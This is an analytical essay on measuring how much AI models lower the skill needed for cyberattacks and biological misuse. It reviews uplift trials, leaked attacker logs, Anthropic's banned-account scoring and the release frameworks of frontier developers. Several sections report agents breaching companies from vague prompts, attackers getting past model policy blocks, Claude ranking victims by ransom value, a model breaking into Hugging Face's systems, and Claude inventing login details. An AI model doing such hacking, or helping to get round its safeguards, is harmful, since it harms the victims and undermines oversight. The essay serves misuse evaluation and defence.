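A tester who gets a working attack from a one-sentence prompt has shown that the model needs few instructions, but not that a novice would get the same result. The tester chose a goal worth pursuing, could tell whether the attack had worked, and knew what to do next. A novice may ask for the wrong thing, believe a false report of success, or throw away a correct answer. Uplift also depends on what the novice could have done without the model, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. Researchers can measure uplift by giving a model to some novices and withholding it from others.

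### How an uplift trial works

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people working with a search engine and other ordinary resources, the model alone, and people working with the model. Random assignment keeps the more skilled or eager people from ending up mostly in the group that has the model.

Let *H* be the success rate of people without the model, *A* that of the model alone, and *C* that of people with the model. The uplift ratio is *C*/*H*, and the synergy ratio is *C* divided by the larger of *H* and *A*. Suppose *H* is 5%, *A* is 60% and *C* is 30%. The uplift ratio is 6, so the model helps people a great deal, but the synergy ratio is 0.5, because people using the model succeed half as often as the model does alone. Researchers who didn't test the model alone would find the sixfold gain but miss this shortfall.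 An evaluator who used the model's 60% to estimate these people's successes would get double the actual number.

If nobody succeeds without the model, *H* is zero and the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, though, the zero may be due to chance. If all 20 novices in a control group fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

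Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% threshold has only about a 50% chance at the stricter one. The stricter threshold is sensible for keeping false findings out of the scientific literature, but for a test of misuse, the added risk of missing a real danger seems too high.

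The guidelines also list problems specific to AI trials. People in the control group may secretly use a model, the developer may update the model halfway through, and volunteers may know more about AI than the population the researchers care about.

### Trials of people hacking with a model

Early evidence of uplift was weak. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), novices completed 39 phases of an attack with a model and 32 without, a 22% increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Skilled attackers completed 6% fewer phases with the model.

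RAND ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people of different skill levels attempted three chains of hacking challenges. The chains covered network operations, attacks on an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

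Most differences in chain completion rates were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains could hardly have shown a difference. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was too small to detect it reliably. Assuming 30% of novices could finish the chain without AI, researchers would need roughly 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each group, counting all skill levels. The result therefore only hints that models help novices, and it is poor evidence that they don't.

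Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though again the difference could be due to chance. Comparing only those who finished may understate the benefit, because a model that helps slower people finish lowers the average speed of that group.

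Safeguards reduced the help people got. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured models as the public could use them, and the uplift might have been larger with safeguards off.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* tested both models and people. Che and colleagues divided eight novice-level hacking tasks into steps that experts had checked, and asked ten models for help with each step. The models rarely refused, and most produced complete code. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with model-written code and some with only the internet. The group with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

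A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, or no effect. Che and colleagues attribute the wide interval to having only eight tasks. They also report that weaker performers closed 47% of their gap to the top performers. Part of this may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next regardless of help. Since the help novices received was code, the comparison seems to measure how well they act on a model's output more than how well they elicit it.

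In the RAND follow-up published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people with chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The prompts needed no hacking knowledge, but a researcher stepped in when a process froze, and one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This unrecorded help probably explains little of such a large difference. No novices took part, so the claim that people without expertise can now do the same is an inference from the prompts.

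### Biology questions, where models often beat their users

Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested the models alone, which most trials do not. Their novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, each worked in one condition and typically did one task. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

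Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts using the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

The models often scored higher still without the novices.

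| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

On the molecular biology questions, novices scored about half as high as a model working alone. The models had received just the question and a standard instruction, without examples or expert hints, so a novice could have matched them with very little prompting skill by giving a model the question and copying its answer. About 83% of the novices with models tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices seem to have lost points by overruling good answers they couldn't judge.

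The novices' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When those with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. An attacker who misjudges his own plan that badly will waste a lot of effort, even if the model has already given him a better one.

Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from the gap. The comparison sometimes uses the best single model, and a novice wouldn't know in advance which one that was. Most of the question sets relied on the same ten people, and some participants had worked on testing or prompting models before. People beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but that exception may be partly an artefact, because a few of them had found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data early.

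### Medical advice and where the help gets lost

A much larger trial shows how a correct answer can fail to reach the user's final decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

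When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see why users failed to name relevant conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users who saw a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and users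 were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also had less at stake than someone planning a crime, who might spend weeks learning to use a model. Still, losses of this size would change a measure of misuse. If the 840 people at the two lowest help levels in the earlier invented example succeeded only 36% as often as the tests suggest, Model B's expected successes would fall from 388.6 to about 168. The 36% is roughly the ratio of the users' success rate to the models' own in Bean and colleagues' study.

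Having another model play the novice doesn't solve the problem. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated users did better than real people, varied less, and only weakly predicted which cases people would get wrong. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. These results weaken the case for a proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and use human trials only for spot checks.

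### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Some tasks also require manual skill. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five practical tasks in a laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models. The researchers blocked AI services for the control group and switched off the models' safety classifiers for the other group. Independent assessors judged success without knowing who had used AI.

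Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for this comparison to show much either way. The group with models was ahead on 21 of 22 smaller steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small harm is possible, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

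*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) complicates the conclusion that reading instructions can't replace hands-on skill. It reanalysed a part of the work that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 people as asking for the right materials, but according to their notebooks, only 29 of them used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the task, so the success rate at the bench was perhaps 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

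Bad advice from the models caused many of the wrong choices. The 2025 models also performed badly on poorly written prompts, while models from 2026 avoided several of the same mistakes and performed better on such prompts. If a new trial confirmed this, it would show that elicitation effort had fallen when measured on real novices' prompts, which is rarer and more useful evidence than another result from experts' prompts.

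One of the people who ran the trial described its lessons in a piece published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). He points out that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it, so it can underestimate what people will manage with more practice or better tools. For example, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. The trial cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while it was running.

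### Whether agents remove the need for skill

These results may mean that the user's skill is still a barrier. People gave chatbots incomplete information, rejected correct answers and trusted wrong ones, so a model's score when tested alone overstates what a novice can do with it. Another interpretation is that these errors come from the exchange between user and chatbot, and that an agent working on its own avoids them.

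There is a good argument for the second reading in the case of hacking. An agent attacking a computer can inspect the target itself, whereas a medical chatbot can't learn about a symptom that only the patient knows and forgets to mention. The agent can also try every suggestion and see which works, while a chatbot user has to pick one. Some of the extra effort can be computation instead of human work. The AI Security Institute found that raising the token limit from 10 to 100 million improved results on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, without requiring any technical sophistication from the operator. The argument is weaker for medicine, where a diagnosis can't be checked quickly, and weaker still for laboratory work that the user must do by hand.

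Contest results on how much hacking agents help people are mixed. In a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. RAND's work had suggested the opposite, that novices gain more. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a student competition in which entries that used autonomous agents, with or without human help, did better than people chatting with a model when challenges needed repeated testing and tools. Neither contest assigned agents at random, so the differences may reflect who chose to use them.

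Single cases can't settle the question either. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used the agent CAI, but it had no comparison group. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which isn't a research study, reported on a beginner who used agents to break into 14 companies.

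RAND's two studies come closest to a direct comparison, but the later one used newer models, agents instead of chatbots, and researchers instead of novices. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate. Agents have probably removed most of the need for skill in self-contained exercises where the target shows plainly whether an attack has worked. A real attack leaves the user more to do, such as choosing a victim, judging whether stolen data is worth anything and staying hidden, and none of these trials tested those tasks.

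### The trial that would separate the two readings

Researchers would randomly assign novices from one population to use the internet alone, a chat model or an agent. All would attempt the same tasks, and the chat model and the agent would share the same underlying model and safeguards. The researchers would also run the agent alone on every task, from a fixed one-sentence prompt. If agents remove the need for skill, novices with the agent should do about as well as the agent alone and much better than novices with the chat model. If skill still matters, novices with the agent should do much worse than the agent alone. A group of experts with the same agent would show how much skill improves the results.

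No published trial appears to have made this comparison by early December 2026. If 10% of novices succeeded with the chat model and 60% with the agent, fewer than 20 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that novices using the agent succeed almost as often as the agent alone would take more people. If both succeeded 80% of the time, ruling out a loss of more than 10 percentage points would take about 125 novices, even if the researchers had run the agent alone often enough to know its success rate almost exactly.

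The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of people. RAND's challenges are now too easy for comparing leading agents, but they are useful for testing novices because Claude Code solved all of them from plain prompts. If novices using the same agent failed often, the cause would most likely be something they did or didn't do.

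## Checking the measure against records of real attackers

Criminals have to do the parts of an attack that the trials left out, and some leave a record of what they asked a model to do and how it went. Coding agents such as Claude Code store their sessions on the computer where they run, so anyone with access to that computer can read the prompts. AI companies can also review the activity of accounts they have banned. Both kinds of record contain instructions from people who wanted to break in and had only their own knowledge to work with. They also show what else the user supplied, such as a stolen password, that a test with a fixed one-sentence prompt leaves out.

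### Who gets into the records

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group, Talos, used logs that attackers had exposed online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Logs collected this way overrepresent careless attackers. Suppose 100 experts and 100 novices attack with a model's help, and two experts and 20 novices expose their logs. Novices would make up 91% of the collection but only half of the attackers.

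flyingpenguin's blog post *Mythos Buster* adds that an attacker who runs a model on his own hardware leaves investigators nothing. This slightly overstates the problem, since police can seize his computer, but no AI company would see his prompts.

Failures are harder still to find. When someone tries and fails to get an attack from a model, there is no victim to discover their files. Records therefore tend to include the number of successes but not the number of attempts, and calculating a solve rate requires both. Banned accounts include some people who failed, but only those whose activity the company noticed, and the company sees only what they did with its own models.

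### Fourteen companies from short prompts

In early 2026 an intruder took over a server and used it to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the machine, its owner copied the intruder's working directory and passed it to OALABS, a security research group, which published its analysis in June. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes complete installations of Claude Code and Codex, with the prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. There were more than 1,000 sessions, so many that OALABS had Claude write a program to sort them. Other files in the directory documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

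Claude did most of the hacking, often from instructions as short as "recon this" (look the target over). flyingpenguin quotes another prompt, in which the attacker asked whether "an attaker has a chance of getting a shell" (control of a command line). According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude filled in the steps the attacker had left out. It researched the services each target exposed, identified likely flaws, wrote the attack code, checked that it had got in and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating what the stolen data might be worth. When the attacker asked about ransom values, Claude ranked the companies in a file titled "Goldmine".

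These prompts look like the bare goal, the lowest help level in the earlier invented example, but the attacker also supplied targets and login details, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. That puts him nearer L1, where the user adds details of the target. He also knew the words "recon" and "shell", and could run agents on a remote machine. "Low-skilled" here seems to mean that he couldn't have written the attacks himself, which OALABS inferred from what he typed.

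He may not have paid for the computing either. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer whose server an intruder broke into on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, the attacker had a copy of the whole installation on a machine he controlled. His directory also held other stolen copies of Claude. The prices per run in the cyber tests are a poor guide to what would stop someone who steals access. The theft also makes the session count less certain, because the directory contained some of the developer's earlier work and OALABS gives "more than 1,000" both for the whole collection and for the attacker's own sessions.

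Safeguards did little to stop the attacker, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old by then. The logs contain nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, and he got past most of them. The models probably blocked or refused more than ten requests, because VPN Central reports that Codex turned down several. OALABS also ran into several blocks while building the program to analyse his logs.

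The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports that he copied an encrypted wallet holding nearly 70 bitcoin and asked Claude to plan how to crack its password. Fadilpašić notes that OALABS found no sign that he sold the data or extorted the companies. He could have done either without telling the agents, but he clearly needed help making money from the attacks, since he also had Codex research how criminals sell access to company networks.

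He was worst at staying anonymous. He ran the agents on someone else's computer, along with their full histories. In one session he asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. In another, while looking into a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

For at least some real companies, then, a model from late 2025 needed no more help than a target and a few plain words. But we don't know how many companies the attacker tried. Fourteen breaches would be a 70% solve rate if he tried 20 companies, but only 0.7% if he tried 2,000. We also have no baseline, so we don't know how many of the 14 he could have breached with free tools, or how much more help an older model would have needed.

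### What prior skill adds

Cisco Talos studied logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what he gets out of a model. One novice in the logs wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic until they stop working. His questions suggested that he had a clear aim but little idea how the program worked. The model built the tool, but the hijacked devices he meant to use, apparently almost 2,000 Android televisions, did not connect properly, and the program was too big for his server. He asked for changes in very basic terms and made little progress.

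Talos treats this as a case of a beginner who could get a tool working but lacked the expertise to improve it. Lack of skill is only part of the explanation, because by the time he wanted improvements, the model's replies had begun to include objections to what he was doing, and these continued. Unlike a programmer, he needed the model's help to make the changes, so we can't tell how far he would have got with safeguards off.

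Another case shows that a person's skill can differ between parts of the same task. A man building a bulk-mail system gave instructions such as "u do it" and expected the model to inspect the server, choose a design, write the code and test it. Talos rated him intermediate to advanced at running mail operations, but novice to intermediate at software. When the system reported that it had delivered all 2,050 messages sent, he recognised the figure as implausible and had the model look for the fault. Someone who knew nothing about bulk mail would probably have accepted it. Even so, one of the basic email authentication checks never worked during the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit his messages.

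The advanced users Talos described put in their effort before the attack. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus had written 15 playbooks and set up more than a dozen specialised agents, which could take an operation from the first search for information to lasting access without human action. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Talos comes closest to a comparison when it describes two people looking for flaws to report for rewards. One, an apparently legitimate researcher, gave the model a list of permitted targets, the kinds of flaw to ignore, the payment for each grade of finding and rules for keeping evidence. He ended up with more than 40 catalogued findings, each with its evidence and a draft report. The other, a much less experienced user, told the model to "be creative" and to use as few tokens as possible. Talos expects reports from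 people like him to be of little value. The two had different targets, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of skill, but it fits Talos's conclusion.

That conclusion rests on about ten cases, which Talos chose to cover a wide range of activity. Talos also judged people's skill partly from the same prompts and code that show their results, so a person whose tool works badly tends to look unskilled. And a criminal who uses AI may owe little of his success to it. In one case, a man who had hijacked hundreds of computers to mine cryptocurrency used AI throughout his servers, but none of the recovered conversations tied AI directly to the mining tools.

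### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can see far more attackers than anyone who recovers files from a few servers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify each user's methods with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

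| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical sophistication, intelligence linking the user to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model well able to enable the harm, used through an agent or a programming interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Serious consequences, actual or potential |

Claude grades technical sophistication from the user's prompts and tool use. It judges how much expertise the work required, how skilled the operator was, whether the tools were custom-made and how deep the capability went.

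Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who builds dangerous malware but has no known victim might score 30 + 30 + 0 = 60 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Addition suits their purpose of deciding which users deserve attention, but they explain that the resulting score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

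Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, which would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way if the accounts were split evenly between the halves. If the scores follow a roughly normal curve, the typical account's score rose by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. That is a substantial change, though a 1.7-fold increase in risky accounts makes it sound larger.

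Part of the rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If investigators got better at seeing what each user did, the same behaviour would score higher in the second half. Users asked for help with a median of 16 techniques in both halves, but the mix changed. Malware-building and similar preparation fell by 12%, while searching for accounts on a network the attacker has already entered rose by 8.9%. That shift fits the claim that more low- and mid-skilled users are now using models in live attacks, but it is small.

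Guru and colleagues also tested whether skilled users got higher scores. They removed technical sophistication from the total score, to avoid correlating it with itself, and then correlated it with the remaining score. The correlation was only *r* = 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% (0.28²) of the variation. They concluded that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets from AI.

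A noisy measure of skill would also produce a weak correlation. Claude sees what a user types and what the agent does, and when an agent writes the attack from a two-word prompt, its tool use reflects the model's skill more than the user's. An expert in a hurry may type the same two words as a beginner. The standard correction for this kind of error is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(*a* × *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of variation in each that reflects real differences. Nobody has published reliabilities for these scores. If they were 0.5 for skill and 0.7 for the other components, the true correlation would be 0.28 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.47.

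The choice of accounts could also weaken the correlation. Investigators are less likely to have looked at users who were both unskilled and harmless, and leaving those users out removes many of the cases in which low skill and low risk go together. Guru and colleagues point out that dropping the skill grade left the top six accounts in the same order and the whole ranking almost unchanged. But the grade is only one input to a component worth 35 points, so removing it could hardly have changed the ranking much.

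### The scaffold behind the most dangerous account

One group of attackers scored 100, the maximum, and used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. According to Guru and colleagues, the group differed in having a scaffold that let Claude link the stages of an attack and act on what it found.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company noticed in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The human operators chose the targets and built the scaffold. Claude then explored the networks, found and tested flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by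 intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each operation. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

The 80 to 90% figure describes how the labour was divided, not how much help the model needed. The people who did the rest could design an attack system and judge its results. They had to judge the results because Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret find. On the earlier invented scale, they provided an expert scaffold (L3) and a little live guidance (L4). The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can save a skilled team a great deal of work, but we can infer little from it about beginners.

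Less than a year later, Anthropic argued in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Part of its argument is that anyone can now download public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the scaffold the espionage group had to build. Several attackers in the new report used these frameworks or adapted versions of them.

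The strongest case for the claim is a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who targeted European parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. He tried to break into 42 organisations and succeeded with at least 14. He then built and published a site where people could search tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen personal data to look up supporters of a political movement by name. He ran the campaign for a month using stolen access to AI models, and one person could hardly have done all this so quickly before.

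But Anthropic does not establish what he could do without a model. He directed several agents at once and had different models check the findings, which suggests some engineering judgement. Other attackers in the report were clearly not beginners. One was a Russian espionage operator, and one group included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for offensive hacking jobs.

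Anthropic also writes that AI has closed the "labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals, and the cases support that narrower claim better. A skilled attacker no longer needs a team. The company says that its cases aren't typical misuse, that people still choose the targets and decide how to make money, and that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step.

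### Whether the findings conflict

Talos found that skill largely determines results, while Guru and colleagues found it a weak predictor of risk. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things. Talos looked at what people managed to build and do. The Anthropic score measures how worrying a user's activity is, so a novice who sends an agent into a live network can score highly even if the attack fails.

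One attacker's files contain evidence for both views. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical ability. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, all protected by weak passwords with no second login check. They used commercial AI models to plan the attacks and to write so many tools that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. At several organisations, they then stole complete databases of login details.

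The same files record repeated failures. When a target had installed its updates, or its network did not match the model's plan, the attackers couldn't debug the attack or think of another way in, so they moved on to easier targets. The notes are available because the attackers left them on a public server, so they are still biased towards careless people. They are less biased towards successful attacks, because they list failures too. AWS's account focuses on plans that people struggled to carry out, and an agent able to test and correct its own commands might have got further.

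An attacker who can move on to another target doesn't need a high success rate. Cisco Talos found a French-speaking operator who had used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automatic system for stealing passwords and source code. He had data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on his target list, or about 0.6%. A help level with a solve rate that low would fail almost any threshold an evaluator might choose, yet he still had 54 victims. His notes also mention a source list of 90 million web addresses, so the rate per address may have been far lower.

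A test on one fixed network can make a model look less useful for this kind of crime than it is, because the criminal can pick the weakest of thousands of targets. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't switch to an easier target, and is more likely to need someone who can work out why an attack has failed. So people can need less skill to start, while the targets they can reach still depend on their skill. The OALABS attacker fits that reading too. He got into 14 companies, but nothing shows that he could profit from them, and he couldn't keep his name out of the logs.

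The limit on what unskilled attackers can do may already have moved. In February 2026, the attackers in AWS's records were stopping at well-protected networks. In December, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and given only the objective, had broken into the institute's hardened range in every run. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it disrupted up to August, so its records cover only what attackers did with weaker models.

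None of these investigations compares how much instruction successive models needed for the same kind of break-in, which would be the most direct check on measured elicitation effort. AI companies have the logs to make this comparison. They could select users of similar skill who attacked targets of similar difficulty, and count the prompts, corrections and technical details each user gave before succeeding. They would need to judge skill from evidence outside the session, such as code the user wrote before he had access to a model, or a CV like the one the OALABS attacker gave Claude to edit.

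## Using the result in a release decision

Whether a measured fall in elicitation effort affects a release depends first on the developer's rules. The leading developers publish policies that describe dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each level requires.

### Where effort enters company rules

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber rules typically use versions of two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Both concern effort, because the user can give the model little help in the first case and the model needs none in the second.

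The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | User | Model acting alone | Bottleneck removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Novice" | No | No |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None named | Automates attacks, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Limits on the scale of attacks |
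| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None named | "given only a high level desired goal" | No |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "basic technical backgrounds" | No | No |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced team | No | "scarce human expertise" |
| Google, chemical to nuclear weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" | No | No |
| Google, cyber | None named | No | No ("sufficient uplift") |

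Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with a California law.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to do a very hard task with the least help, given only the goal. If a new model needed only a written plan where the old one needed a live expert, many more people could use it, but it would not cross that threshold. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar complaint about the High level: it requires automation, but models might give human attackers a massive boost before they automate anything.

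Google's cyber level could take account of such a change, because it depends only on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". But applying it would require an estimate of how much harm the easier access would add. The policies also leave words such as "significant" undefined, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, gives an example of a numerical threshold. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if it solves, half the time, challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of hiring experts. The AI Security Institute's best results, 14-hour tasks at 80% reliability, suggest that current models already meet the first condition. The threshold limits cost but doesn't specify the user's skill.

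Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so the baseline doesn't move with each new model. But when deciding on a release, it also considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It may therefore release a model over the threshold because a rival already offers much the same capability. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but if that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

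### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Its public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), adds an argument about effort. It describes a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and says that "the cost, effort, and level of expertise required" had dropped dramatically.

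The evidence was stronger for the first claim, because Anthropic gave the model and Opus 4.6 the same help when comparing them. The low elicitation effort seems to have served mainly to explain why such a capable model would be dangerous if many people could use it. The decision was also a matter of judgement. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

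The blogger thezvi made the case for it more strongly in *Claude Mythos*, writing that open release would have given zero-day attacks to "anyone with a credit card". That understates the effort needed, given the cost and specialist design of the OpenBSD search, although an attacker could have copied the method once Anthropic described it.

Eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations received the model for defensive work. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering models of this class to everyone. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, so that it would not have to block the whole subject. In October 2026 it opened three tiers of access with fewer blocks for vetted security professionals. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company's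 draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards counts material reductions in expertise, time or resources, so effort is now an explicit part of the rating.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 3 September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and released the model widely.

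Low effort counted in this decision because it is part of the definition of Critical. A model is Critical if it can develop zero-day attacks on many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system while OpenAI's experts watched. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not offer knowledge or ideas.

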